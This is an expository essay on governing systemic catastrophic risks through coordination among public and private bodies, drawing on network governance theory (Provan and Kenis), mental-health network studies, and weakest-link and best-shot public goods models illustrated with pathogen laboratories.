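# Governing systemic catastrophic risk through coordination among public and private bodies

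## What governance by coordination is, and what counts as a systemic catastrophe

Governance means steering collective action through rules, funding, persuasion and agreement, and governments are not the only bodies that do it. The work of dealing with large dangers is nearly always split among several bodies. In a pandemic, a health ministry draws up the plan, private firms make the vaccine, hospitals and pharmacies inject it, and the World Health Organization advises governments but cannot command them. Those in charge spend most of their effort getting others to act together and do little of the work themselves.

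For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who dealt with the governance of AI or biotechnology for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations, the European Commission, civil society groups and firms. Most doubted that existing arrangements would work. "If a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late", a UN policy lead on health security told them in early 2020, speaking of pandemics. Yet several thought the most promising way forward lay outside government. Sixteen people recruited largely through personal contacts cannot represent a profession, but their views raise a real puzzle, because they distrusted arrangements that were already loose and hoped for a remedy that was even looser.

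Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter a great deal, seem to have come close to asking how much a body can achieve when it mostly coordinates. In a December 2018 draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, David Manheim proposed that a certain type of complexity is itself a source of catastrophic risk. Pegram and Kreienkamp (2019) argued in *Governing Complexity* that inherited governing structures do not suit such risks. Fisher and Sandberg (2022) probably come nearest in *A Safe Governance Space for Humanity*, which asks what conditions governance must meet in a world of interlinked networks, where a small change in one part can grow into a dramatic change in the whole with little or no warning. *Research questions that could have a big social impact, organised by discipline*, a long list of open problems from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation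 with longtermist leanings, includes the best design of international institutions for global public goods but not this question.

### Who holds the capacity to act

Governance is broader than government, which is the set of public bodies that hold legal authority over a territory. Jacobzone, Baubion and colleagues, writing for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) and IIASA (a systems-research institute in Austria), include in public governance all the formal and informal arrangements that determine how people make and carry out public decisions.

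Scholars have never settled on one definition of governance, and *Complex Governance Networks* (Morçöl, 2014) presents several. The World Bank's definition concerns how rulers get their authority and how they make and enforce rules. Public management researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the funding and oversight of private organisations that provide public services under contract. Lynn, Heinrich and Hill mean the direction, control and coordination of wholly or partly autonomous people and organisations, on behalf of interests to which all of them contribute. Only this last definition covers bodies with neither subjects nor money, and such bodies do much of the work on catastrophic risk. But it is so wide that almost any meeting can count as governance, so one has to look at what a given body can do.

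Coordination is getting organisations that do not command one another to fit their actions together. Direct delivery is a public body doing the work with its own staff, money and equipment. Both draw on delivery capacity, meaning the staff, equipment, knowledge and legal power needed to do the work, whoever holds them. A country can therefore have excellent capacity to vaccinate even if its health ministry employs almost no nurses.

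The meaning of "delivery capacity" also varies. *Capacity in regulation*, published in Risk & Regulation and building on work by Lodge and Wegrich, uses it in the narrower sense of an ability to organise regulatory processes, and lists it alongside analysis, oversight and coordination. The Hertie School, in *The Governance Report 2014*, scores countries on a similar list and concedes that people dispute what "more" capacity would consist of. Both lists treat coordination as a separate capacity. It takes people who know which hospital has the freezers and whom to ring there, so a body that owns no equipment can coordinate better than one that owns a great deal.

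A city fire brigade putting out a house fire is close to pure direct delivery. The city pays the crew, owns the engine and gives the officer in charge the legal right to break down the door. But a utility supplies the water, a telephone company's network carries the call, and in a big fire the next town sends its own crews under a negotiated agreement.

A ministry that pays hospitals and firms to vaccinate controls the funding but has given up most of the staff and equipment. It can set a price, demand records and withhold payment, which gives it strong influence, but only over hospitals that want the contract. If the country has too few trained vaccinators when they are needed, a larger budget will not produce them in time. A ministry that has bought services for twenty years may also no longer know enough about the work to tell a good bid from a bad one, or to step in when a contractor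 collapses.

The standards forum has no budget and no powers. Firms send engineers to agree on a specification, which any firm can ignore if it would rather not bear the cost. Firms often follow it because customers ask for it or because incompatible equipment is useless. But if a regulator copies it into law, or insurers refuse to cover anyone who departs from it, the specification binds the entire industry, even though the forum still has no powers.

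The difference between doing and coordinating is one of degree. It depends on how much of the delivery capacity the governing body holds itself and what it can do to a partner who refuses. Most arrangements fall between the two and use several means at once. For the protection of critical infrastructure alone, Jacobzone and colleagues report that the OECD has identified up to 22 policy tools, from prescriptive regulation and compensation schemes to voluntary partnerships. Mixtures are also normal between states. ENSURED's *Governing in Complexity*, a study of global institutions, found that overlapping bodies were most robust where they worked within some hierarchy and the major states agreed on the goals. A network consists of three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a shared goal as well as their own. Its members may govern it together, or one leading member or a separate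 office may do so.

Scholars disagree about how special the state's role remains. Rhodes argued in 1997 that the state is no longer a unified sovereign and consists of networks of governmental and other actors. Kettl and Agranoff reply that governments still play a special part and can steer and control the other actors. Morçöl thinks the question needs more work. In catastrophes, at least, part of the state's special role is clear, since it can confine the sick or close a bank without anyone's agreement.

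### What makes a catastrophe systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system stops working. A systemic catastrophe is very large harm that arises or grows through such spreading. For example, one bank's failure may bring down others until a country's whole financial system no longer functions. By contrast, Renn, Lucas and colleagues (2017), in *Things are different today*, class the failure of a single bank whose depositors all want their money at once as a conventional risk, like a house burning down. Insurance and safety rules handle both.

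Short definitions like this are easy to criticize. Kaufman and Scott's widely quoted definition describes breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to its parts, with most or all of the parts moving together. Renn and colleagues point out that this also fits the death of any living thing and the lighting of a match. Requiring that the failure spread from part to part helps only a little, since a flame also spreads through a match. It helps more to say which system one means and who depends on it. Renn and colleagues do this by starting from agreed examples, including the financial crisis, climate change and a slide into a third world war, and listing what these have in common: global reach, dense interconnection, effects out of proportion to their causes (often with unknown tipping points), and an element of chance, so that more than one future is possible. Global reach seems too strict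 a requirement. If a country's power grid failed in midwinter and disabled the water supply and the hospitals, the harm could be enormous and would have grown by spreading, even if it stopped at the border. There is also no sharp line where harm becomes "very large".

A large local disaster differs from a systemic catastrophe in how the harm comes about. An earthquake that levels a city may kill more people than many systemic failures do, but the damage does not spread to the next city, whose doctors and engineers can come and help. One event can do both kinds of harm. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the later version of his 2018 draft, Manheim recounts how, after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers learned that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. A shortage of metallic paint is not a catastrophe, but a similar shortage of food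 or insulin might be.

Existential risk concerns human extinction and other outcomes that would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg argue in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020) that a catastrophe must kill everybody or prevent a long-term recovery to cause extinction. They distinguish such risks from the wider field of "global systemic risk", where the damage may be only economic. A banking collapse could ruin millions of people without threatening the species, while a gamma-ray burst could cause extinction without spreading through any human system. But the two categories overlap. Manheim argues that increasingly interdependent technologies could, if they become fragile enough, fail together so badly that civilisation does not recover.

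Systemic risks are also especially awkward to govern. IRGC, a risk governance centre in Lausanne, describes the problem in its *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018) as "distributed responsibility", meaning that everyone answers for some part of the system and no one has the legitimacy to act on all of it. In one of IRGC's examples, commercial shrimp farms replaced mangrove forests along the coast in Southeast Asia. Each farm cleared its own patch, but the mangroves had sheltered the whole coast, and places that kept them lost less in the 2004 tsunami.

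### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Disaster researchers insist that a dangerous event is only one ingredient of a disaster, as the mangroves illustrate. Cooke's introduction to the field for forecasters lists the ingredients. The hazard is the harmful phenomenon itself. Exposure is the presence of people and things where it strikes, and vulnerability is their tendency to suffer harm when it does. Response is what people do just before, during and straight after, which may make matters better or worse. Adaptive capacity is the skills and resources that people can draw on to cope.

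Suppose an earthquake strikes a village. The earthquake is the hazard, and the village is exposed because it stands in an earthquake zone. Badly built houses and the lack of a warning system make it vulnerable. Its people have tools and experience of earthquakes, and the relief operation they organise is the response. Coordination cannot prevent an earthquake, but a building code or a warning system would reduce the number of deaths. If the only granary collapses, the disaster may spread by causing a famine.

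People sometimes write the scheme as an equation, with risk as the product of its parts. Cooke warns against plugging in numbers, since the categories overlap. The scheme is useful for identifying more places where someone might intervene. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) extend it to existential risk and sort vulnerabilities by origin. Some come from being human or from our place in space and time, while others come from failing to act, acting wrongly, or someone's deliberate design. Governance can do little about the first group beyond adapting to it, but it can do a good deal about the rest.

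### Three stages of control

"Controlling" a catastrophe can mean preventing the trigger, stopping the spread or limiting the damage. The division adapts the work of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, who describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from finishing everyone off. If *c* is the probability that a danger gets past prevention, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience, the probability of extinction is

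*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

With the illustrative values *c* = 0.1, *g* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.02, *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand. Halving any of the three factors halves *p*, but subtracting 0.05 from *c* cuts *p* in half, while subtracting 0.05 from *g* cuts it by only a tenth. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that one should ask which factor can be halved the most times for a given sum and that, because returns diminish, a large enough budget should be spread across all three. A big asteroid is an exception. Its impact causes a global catastrophe almost at once, so *g* is close to 1 and money spent on stopping the spread is wasted. An epidemic starts small and grows, which leaves time to act.

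The formula has limits, some of them noted in the original paper. It leaves out interactions between the layers. For example, travel restrictions that slow a virus may also slow the research that would have made it harmless. For a catastrophe short of extinction, the last factor has to become an amount of harm, so the expected loss is roughly *c* × *g* × the damage done once the failure has spread. The stages also overlap, since a vaccine stockpile helps both to stop the spread and to limit the damage.

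Coordination may work well at one stage and badly at another, because organisations have to do different things at each. Prevention depends on how many people it takes to cause the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish dangers that a small group can set off, such as the escape of an engineered pathogen, from those that require very many people to act, such as the burning of fossil fuels. They put the rough boundary at a hundred thousand to a million people. If any one of a hundred laboratories could cause the accident, an agreement that ninety-nine of them keep still leaves the risk from the hundredth, and a coordinator without legal power has no good way to deal with it. If the harm builds up from everybody's emissions, an agreement that covers half the emitters still does some good.

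A lack of attention can limit coordination as much as a lack of authority. The Global Challenges Foundation notes in the *Conclusion* to its 2026 report that the world mobilises a coordinated response to a near-Earth asteroid once the chance of an impact passes one per cent. Nothing comparable exists for the collapse of the Atlantic current system that warms Europe, which the foundation considers far more likely. Law does not explain the difference, since Rhodes and Kemp's *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* lists asteroid impacts among the areas where international rules have more gaps than effective policy.

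Stopping the spread depends mostly on acting quickly, but independent organisations need time to agree. When a threat doubles every few days, a crude plan tonight may be worth more than a good one next month. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name three features that make a cascade harder to stop. It may hamper cooperation, for instance by cutting communications or destroying trust. It may go unrecognised while it grows, as a disease with a long incubation period does. Or it may run too fast for anyone to react. They advise detecting cascades early, keeping response teams standing, and making sure the cascade cannot disable the plan, for example by not storing instructions for a power cut only on a computer.

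Limiting the damage can work even when only some bodies cooperate. A hospital with its own generator and a town with a month of food are better off whatever their neighbours do, so a coordinator who persuades only half the towns still protects that half. But the generators and food must be in place beforehand, and somebody has to pay for them in years when nothing happens. Manheim explains that firms left to themselves will spend less on safety than the rest of society would want, because a firm can lose no more than it is worth, however much its failure costs everyone else.

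## How networks of independent organisations are governed

Getting towns and hospitals to stock food and generators means finding them, persuading them and often paying them. In many countries, a public agency with few staff of its own does this work. *Governing the Hollow State* (Milward and Provan, 2000) uses "hollow state" as a metaphor for this way of working, in which third parties, often nonprofit organisations, deliver social services and generally act in the state's name.

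The use of networks grew up around ordinary services. In American health and welfare work, as Provan and Milward (2001) explain in *Do Networks Really Work?*, clients tend to have several problems at once, while professionals train in narrow fields and agencies are funded for one kind of service. Somebody with schizophrenia may need medication, a flat and help with a court case, which no single agency provides. A network lets agencies meet all of a client's needs while keeping most of their independence. Networks also suit services that politicians cannot or will not run centrally. *Network evolution and performance under public contracting* describes contracting out such work as part of the New Public Management, a worldwide movement to run government more like a business, which spread despite worries about the cost of monitoring contractors.

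Goldsmith and Eggers made the best-known popular case for the shift to governing through networks in *Governing by Network* (2004). They attributed it to four trends: governments were hiring more firms and charities, agencies were working together across departments, digital technology had made it cheaper to work with outsiders, and citizens wanted more choice. They argued that an official's job is now less to manage staff than to coordinate resources that mostly belong to others.

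A health ministry that wants a reserve of protective masks can use a market, a hierarchy or a network. In a market, price determines the supplier, and the ministry can go to another seller if it is dissatisfied. In a hierarchy, it orders its own depot to hold the masks. In a network, it might get thirty hospitals to agree that each will keep a share and lend to whichever runs short. The hospitals do not work for one another, so the network lasts only while each expects the others to keep the agreement.

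No one has much power to enforce rules in a network of independent organisations. This matters more here than the scholarly debate over whether a network is a blend of market and hierarchy or a distinct form of organisation. Provan and Kenis (2008), in *Modes of Network Governance*, point out that members are usually only loosely accountable for the shared goal and follow the rules voluntarily, even where a law or a funder has required them to join. Researchers had tended to avoid asking how networks are governed, partly because governing seemed to imply someone in charge.

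### Three forms and their conditions

Provan and Kenis sort networks by whether one organisation acts as broker for the rest and, if so, whether it is a member of the network. Under shared governance, there is no broker. The members make decisions together in formal or informal meetings, and none of them represents the whole network. Under a lead organisation, one member coordinates all the main decisions while doing its own share of the work. A hospital may lead a community health network, for example, and the police usually lead in community policing. The lead may pay the running costs, collect contributions from the other members, or control the grant they all depend on.

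A network administrative organisation is a separate body that governs the network and provides none of its services. It can be a single person or an office with a director, staff and a board that includes members. The Universal Postal Union, through which countries arrange to deliver one another's mail, works partly this way. Its member states set policy in a congress and a permanent administrative body carries it out, according to a study discussed in *Modes of network governance revisited* (van den Oord, Kenis and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research that followed the 2008 article.

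Provan and Kenis hold that no form of network governance is best everywhere and that four conditions decide which is likely to work. The first is how widely members trust one another across the whole network, so a close friendship between two members counts for little. The second is the number of participants, because each addition makes joint decisions harder. The third is agreement on both the network's purpose and how to pursue it. The fourth is the network-level skills that the joint work requires and members may lack, such as checking quality, settling disputes or dealing with a demanding funder.

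| Form | Trust among members | Number of participants | Agreement on goals | Need for network-level skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few, ideally below six to eight | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Sparse, and centred on the lead | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Network administrative organisation | Moderate, with members monitoring the office | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

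Provan and Kenis reason that a lead organisation can govern a network with little trust and weak agreement on goals. Its network is a set of separate relationships, each between the lead and one other member, so the others need not trust one another much. The lead also takes most of the decisions and can hold to a goal about which the rest are lukewarm, although Provan and Kenis doubt that this can last. A neutral administrative organisation needs more trust and agreement among the members, because they have to supervise it together. Provan and Kenis expect a network to work badly, dissolve or change its form if the conditions do not suit that form, and they expect this more strongly the more mismatches there are.

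### Eight laboratories, then two hundred

Eight laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens might agree to tell one another about leaks, failed filters and near misses. Shared governance would suit them if their safety officers had known one another for years, they all wanted fewer accidents, and the job took little more than a monthly call and a shared file. Eight is at the upper edge of what Provan and Kenis recommend, but they allow that a network with dense trust can manage more members. If each laboratory takes three minutes to report, the call lasts 24 minutes, and a laboratory that has nothing to report month after month stands out.

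Shared governance in a network of eight laboratories depends mostly on trust. A laboratory that admits to a leak gives the other seven information they could pass to a journalist or a funder, so it will admit a leak only if it expects them to keep quiet. If three of the eight were commercial rivals, shared governance might fail even in a network this small.

If the network grows from eight laboratories to two hundred, the number of pairs rises from 28 to 19,900. A network of *n* members has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number grows roughly with the square of the membership, not exponentially as Provan and Kenis write. The monthly call would last ten hours, and laboratories in thirty countries will describe the same failure in different words. Somebody has to write a common form, run a secure database, remove names, notice that the same valve has failed in nine places, and answer regulators'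 calls. Few laboratories have staff to spare for this work.

The network's size and the skills it needs both favour an administrative organisation, a small neutral office that collects the reports and is supervised by an elected board. Each laboratory then has to trust one office and its board instead of 199 other laboratories. The largest laboratory might already have a good database, but if it led the network, the others would be sending records of their mistakes to a competitor for grants and staff, and it could leave its own accidents unreported. A lead organisation would make more sense for a few dozen laboratories that already depended on a large one for samples or training.

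If the two hundred organisations have little trust in each other and disagree about what the data are for, they match no row of the table. Their number and need for skills favour an administrative organisation, but their low trust and weak agreement favour a lead organisation. On Provan and Kenis's reasoning, they would have trouble under any form. Worldwide networks that guard against rare dangers are probably more like this group than like the eight organisations that have long known each other. A central office also cannot get reports from laboratories that never joined the network.

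Provan and Kenis expect networks that survive to move from shared governance towards governance by a broker, and from a lead organisation towards a separate office, but seldom back. Members have to choose to hand over control, and they may put this off until the monthly call has become useless.

### Three tensions

Even a governance form that suits the network's conditions involves trade-offs. Provan and Kenis describe three, though they concede that nobody had yet studied empirically how these play out.

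Efficiency conflicts with inclusion. If all members take part in every decision, they stay committed, but the work takes up much of their time. Enthusiasm fades, a few members end up doing most of the work, and they gain control anyway. Having one organisation lead saves time, but the others may lose interest or find that the network now serves the leader's needs. A separate administrative organisation balances the two aims, though it favours efficiency. Members' representatives settle the large questions and staff handle the rest, at the risk that members come to see the office as one more bureaucracy.

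A network also needs both internal and external legitimacy. Internal legitimacy is the members' belief that cooperating is proper and worth the trouble, which rivals do not take for granted. External legitimacy is the willingness of funders, governments and the public to treat the network as a real body. Suppose a ministry offers the two hundred laboratories money on condition that the office publish a league table of accidents. The table would impress the ministry, but many laboratories would stop reporting accidents. Shared governance favours internal legitimacy, while a lead organisation favours external legitimacy. Administrative organisations tend to address them in turn. Provan and Kenis cite an earlier study by Human and Provan of networks of small firms, which attended to the neglected kind of legitimacy only after a crisis.

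Finally, flexibility conflicts with stability. Under shared governance, members come and go and the rules change with them, which suits short projects. The two brokered forms are steadier, which lets members learn one another's strengths and weaknesses. Controlling a catastrophe requires both qualities at different stages. A laboratory network preventing accidents needs people to file routine reports in the same format for decades. Stopping an outbreak may require bringing in new partners within days. Incident command, in which emergency services from different agencies accept a temporary chain of command, is one attempt to provide both flexibility and stability.

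### Four mental-health systems compared

Much of this thinking goes back to *A Preliminary Theory of Interorganizational Network Effectiveness* (Provan and Milward, 1995), which studied the agencies serving people with serious mental illness in the American cities of Akron, Albuquerque, Providence and Tucson. Provan and Milward treated each city's agencies as one network and compared the networks as wholes, which researchers had rarely done. They studied each network through surveys, interviews, documents and direct observation. They defined effectiveness as the well-being of clients, not good relations among agencies, and measured it by combining outcome data from samples of clients, their families and their case managers in each city.

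Providence performed best in the comparison. Its services ran through a single core agency, and Provan and Milward concluded that this kind of central integration helps clients more than dense links among all the agencies do. They also concluded that the state should control the network's money directly rather than through several layers of authority, and that the system should be stable and have adequate resources. Provan and Kenis later noted that stability mattered even where resources fell short.

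The study was carefully designed, but four cities are too few to separate the effects of four conditions, so its title rightly calls the work preliminary. If each condition is either present or absent, there are sixteen combinations, and four cities can show at most four. Providence could have done well because of its core agency, its money or something else about the city. Raab, a researcher at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, later repeated the study closely and added four Dutch networks. According to the USC Bedrosian Center's *Heading towards a Network Theory of Effectiveness*, an announcement of a talk on the work, the larger set confirmed that the original conditions mattered.

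Other evidence on centralisation is less favourable. In 1986 an American foundation began a five-year programme in nine cities. *Evaluating the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation Program on Chronic Mental Illness* describes a central mental health authority for each city as the programme's key element. According to *Continuity of Care and Client Outcomes in the RWJ Foundation Program*, the designers expected central administration to improve services, and better services to improve clients' lives. In Denver, one of the nine cities, *Client Outcomes II*, by Shern, Wilson and colleagues, found changes in clients' symptoms, satisfaction and continuity of care, but no effect of the reform on most measures of quality of life. Staff grew more dissatisfied, and the researchers raised the possibility that centralising had done harm. A financial crisis struck during the reform, so the Denver results are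 not conclusive either.

Results from other fields are also mixed. *What Determines the Effectiveness of Neighborhood Governance Networks?*, a conference paper, found no support for a positive effect of centralisation. *Network Effectiveness in Context*, a study of education networks, identifies three combinations of conditions associated with greater student achievement. Two of them include decentralised governance, and one of those two occurred in larger networks with less money. If decentralised governance there means something close to shared governance, this result also fits poorly with the 2008 theory, which reserves that form for small groups.

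### What counts as an effective network

The ranking of the four cities' networks in the 1995 study also depended on whether clients, families or case managers assessed them, as Kenis and Provan (2009) recall in *Towards an exogenous theory of public network performance*. They see this as a general difficulty. One person may judge a railway by its punctuality and another by its comfort, and no experiment can show which standard is right. The choice depends on values, and researchers should state which standard they have chosen.

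Provan and Milward had earlier sorted the possible standards for judging a network by level. For the community, one can ask what the network costs, whether the problem has become rarer, and whether the public thinks somebody is solving it. For the network itself, one can look at the number of members, the range of services, and how far it avoids duplicating them. A single agency may judge the network by what it does for the agency's own survival, reputation or income. A network can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Agencies that share clients may work together to keep problems out of public view, for example by moving homeless people out of the business district. This can please voters without doing much for the homeless.

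Kenis and Provan regard every standard for judging a network's performance as legitimate, but they consider some standards unfair to some networks. Networks that serve seriously ill people, for example, may need three to five years to improve clients' lives, so it makes no sense to condemn one for not having done so after two. They also criticise researchers for treating trust, communication or commitment as measures of performance. These may help a network to perform, but a network could have plenty of each and achieve nothing.

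### What later research found

Fifteen years after the 2008 article, van den Oord and colleagues reviewed how researchers had used its theory. They collected 1,357 journal articles that cited the article and kept the 184 that studied whole networks empirically. Many of these studies used the theory's three forms to describe networks. Among studies of a single form, 12 concerned shared governance, 35 a lead organisation and 50 an administrative organisation. Others described hybrids.

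The theory's predictions had hardly been tested. Only six of the 184 studies considered all four conditions, and two of those six concerned networks that fitted none of the original forms. One study partly supported the prediction about trust under shared governance. For lead organisations, one study supported the predictions about trust and size, while another, from a developing country, contradicted those about trust and agreement. Its author attributed the difference to members' dependence on others for resources. The predictions about administrative organisations had more support. Two studies clearly supported them, one did so implicitly and one had mixed results. The reviewers, who included Kenis, a co-author of the theory, concluded that all eight propositions in the original article were "still to be verified".

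The few studies that followed networks over time gave mixed support for the predicted path. A European network of human rights institutions followed this path, moving from informal cooperation to a lead organisation and then to a separate office. But another network shifted from a lead organisation towards partly shared governance as its members rebuilt trust, and a system for adapting to rising seas began with a central group and became less centralised.

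More studies of the same kind would not help much. About 85 per cent of the 184 studies were case studies, 77 per cent looked at a network at one point in time, and most came from Europe and North America. The 47 that dealt explicitly with effectiveness linked it more often with brokered forms than with shared governance. Brokered forms may have a real advantage, but it may also be that larger and better-funded networks, which would do well anyway, are the ones that can afford a broker. The table of conditions is therefore best read as organised common sense. It is useful for spotting an obvious mismatch but too weakly tested to justify imposing one form on every network.

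### From routine services to rare catastrophes

The review covers a few networks for emergencies and public safety, but the largest group of studies, 68, concern health and social work. A mental-health network meets its clients every week, and researchers can ask them how they are. It is harder to tell whether a network set up to prevent a catastrophe is working, because most years would pass without one anyway.

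Suppose a network of two hundred laboratories, by sharing data, halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic escape from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of twenty years without an escape would then be 0.995²⁰, or about 90 per cent, compared with 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, without the network. Twenty years without an escape would therefore be weak evidence that the network worked. *Combining structure, governance, and context* compares 39 Dutch crime-prevention networks, which was possible because crime is common. Researchers will never have 39 comparable networks against engineered pandemics, each with a record of successes and failures.

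Evaluators will therefore use substitute measures, such as the number of members or of reported near misses. Counting near misses is better but ambiguous, because if reports double, the laboratories may have become either more careless or more honest. Evaluators would need another check to tell which, such as unannounced inspections, and a voluntary network may be unable to arrange these.

Some standards of effectiveness even reverse for catastrophes. Provan and Milward count the absence of duplicated services as a mark of an effective network, which is sensible for a city with a tight budget, but networks that prepare for catastrophes often need duplication. If two laboratories can both identify a new virus, one can continue the work when a flood closes the other. A central agency like the one that served Providence so well can also be a weakness, because a power cut at that one office disrupts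 the whole network.

How well the findings apply also depends on the stage of control. Mental-health agencies mostly care for people who are already ill, so the 1995 evidence is most relevant to limiting the damage, where the comparison is fairly good. If one of twenty agencies is incompetent, its clients suffer but the other nineteen still do some good, so an average over clients is a reasonable measure. An average would be misleading for preventing the trigger, because one careless laboratory can cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. A network meant to stop the spread may face its only real test in its second year, which is too early if it needs three to five years to show results.

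The condition of direct control by the state is also hard to reproduce. Each American city was under a state government that could supply or withhold money, but two hundred laboratories in thirty countries answer to thirty governments. These studies cannot show whether a voluntary network can work without a public authority that could step in.

Some of the reasoning still applies because it doesn't depend on the kind of service. The number of pairs of members grows with the size of the network in the same way whatever they discuss, and an organisation in any field will hesitate to admit a mistake to a competitor. Ordinary networks may also build relationships that are useful later. Provan and Milward imagine agencies and firms that fail to reduce crime in a neighbourhood but learn whom to trust, and so carry out a later programme more smoothly. Hospitals that have spent years quarrelling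 over shared patients might likewise know whom to call in a pandemic. That is plausible, but it is also the easiest case, because the hospitals already know one another.

Provan and Kenis's theory covers only networks of organisations that already work towards a common goal, and they remark that there may be little point in a network where agreement is extremely low. A mental-health agency gains clients, funds and standing by joining a network, but a laboratory that hides its accidents may gain more by staying out.

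## When independent organisations have reason to cooperate

In a coordination game, each party wants to match the others, so a rule holds once everyone knows what it is. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is an example. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett describes how Gibraltar changed sides in 1929 to reduce accidents involving traffic with Spain, and how Sweden did the same in 1967 because of its own cross-border traffic. Neither had to be forced. A laboratory that hides its accidents also endangers other people, but it calls for a different remedy.

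A laboratory that reports a leak suffers the embarrassment, while the other 199 laboratories in its network benefit. All 200 may prefer that everyone reports rather than no one, yet each may do best by reading the others' reports and filing none. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A small office can settle which form the laboratories use, because they all want to use the same one, but it cannot get them to accept a disadvantage for the others' benefit unless it changes what each stands to gain or lose.

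The protection everyone gets from such reports is a public good, meaning that one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others and nobody can be excluded. Barrett's example is a dark night sky. If a town dims its lamps, everyone nearby sees the meteor shower better, including neighbours who left their own lamps on. Those neighbours are free riding, which means enjoying a public good without contributing to it. Governments deal with free riding at home by taxing people and punishing those who evade the tax. No authority can do that to sovereign states, so an agreement among them lasts only if each has its own reason to keep it.

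### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

How much harm free riding does depends on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasts the usual case, in which efforts add up, with one in which only the smallest effort counts. Together with the opposite case, in which only the largest counts, this gives three kinds of protection. If *x*₁ to *xₙ* are the efforts of *n* organisations and *X* is the protection they all get, the formulas are:

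| Kind of protection | Formula | Barrett's example |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *xₙ* | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions |
| Weakest link | *X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*) | Eradicating a disease |
| Best effort | *X* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*) | Inventing a vaccine |

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, gives the example of a city under attack. If its defence depends on the overall strength of one wall, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will come over the wall at its lowest point, the defence depends on the builder who makes the least effort. If the city has several walls, one inside another, it depends only on the highest.

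Varian's model also covers incentives. Suppose two companies share a computer system that works with probability 1 − *e*^(−*X*). Under total effort, *X* is the sum of the two companies' efforts. Each unit of effort costs 1, and a working system is worth 10 to the first company and 5 to the second. The first company adds effort until another unit is worth no more than it costs, at *X* = ln 10, or about 2.3, which makes the system 90 per cent reliable. The second company does nothing, because at that level another unit is worth only 0.5 to it. If the two chose together, they would raise *X* to ln 15, or about 2.7, which would make the system 93 per cent reliable.

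Under the weakest-link rule, the first company would be willing to supply 2.3 units of effort, but the second stops at ln 5, about 1.6, and any effort beyond that is wasted. The system is therefore at most 80 per cent reliable, compared with the 87 per cent that would be best for the two companies jointly. Unlike the total-effort rule, where the company that gains most relative to cost does the work, the weakest-link rule limits reliability to the level chosen by the company that gains least.

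One advantage of the weakest-link rule is that nobody can free ride on a neighbour's extra effort, because effort above the lowest level adds nothing. Varian shows that if all parties are identical, each will want the level that is best for the group, however many they are, whereas under total effort the shortfall grows with the number of parties. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in games played for money and, as theory predicted, found the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best effort. However, any level of matching effort up to the best one is stable, including zero, because a party that expects the others to do nothing has no reason to act. Varian suggests that a legal standard of due care can help simply because everybody then knows which level to expect.

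Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem with good incentives. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because eradication would end the need to vaccinate. Barrett cites estimates that the campaign cost about $100 million in outside aid and has saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Despite this shared interest, the campaign nearly failed because some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease and rich countries made only small voluntary contributions.

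One willing party can provide best-effort protection. According to Barrett, if the country with most to gain gets a benefit *B*₁ larger than the whole cost *C*, it will probably pay alone, and everyone else can use the result. The March of Dimes, an American charity, funded the research behind both polio vaccines, which the whole world then used. If *C* exceeds *B*₁ but is less than the sum of everybody's benefits, countries have to pool their money, as European states did for the physics laboratory CERN. Vaccines against diseases that rich countries do not have are hard to fund because no country with the money has much reason to pay first.

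Real dangers rarely fit one formula. Hirshleifer allows for cases between the sum and the minimum by ranking contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. Total effort gives every contribution a weight of one, while the weakest-link rule gives the smallest a weight of one and the rest zero. Most infection control probably falls between these two, since the worst hospital does the most damage but the second worst does some too. As a rough guide, preventing the trigger is often a weakest-link problem because one accident can be enough to start a catastrophe, slowing an epidemic is closer to total effort, and finding a drug or vaccine that limits the damage depends on the best effort.

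### Fifty careful bodies and five long shots

If ten organisations must all avoid an accident, and each does so with probability 99 per cent in a given year, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent. With fifty organisations it is 0.99⁵⁰, or 61 per cent, and with the two hundred laboratories of the earlier example it is 13 per cent. For fifty organisations to have a 90 per cent chance, each would have to be 99.8 per cent reliable, which means one-fifth as many accidents. Licensing more laboratories lowers the chance that all succeed, but adding members to a treaty does not if they were already handling the pathogens.

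When only one success is needed, adding teams makes success more likely. If five independent teams each have a 30 per cent chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or 17 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83 per cent.

Both sums assume that the organisations succeed independently of one another. Suppose instead that all five teams aim at the same part of the virus, and that there is an even chance that this target can work. If it can, each team has a 60 per cent chance of success, and if it cannot, each has none. Each team still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls from 83 to 49 per cent. A coordinator who pays for five vaccine projects should therefore care more about whether the projects use different approaches than about whether the teams cooperate.

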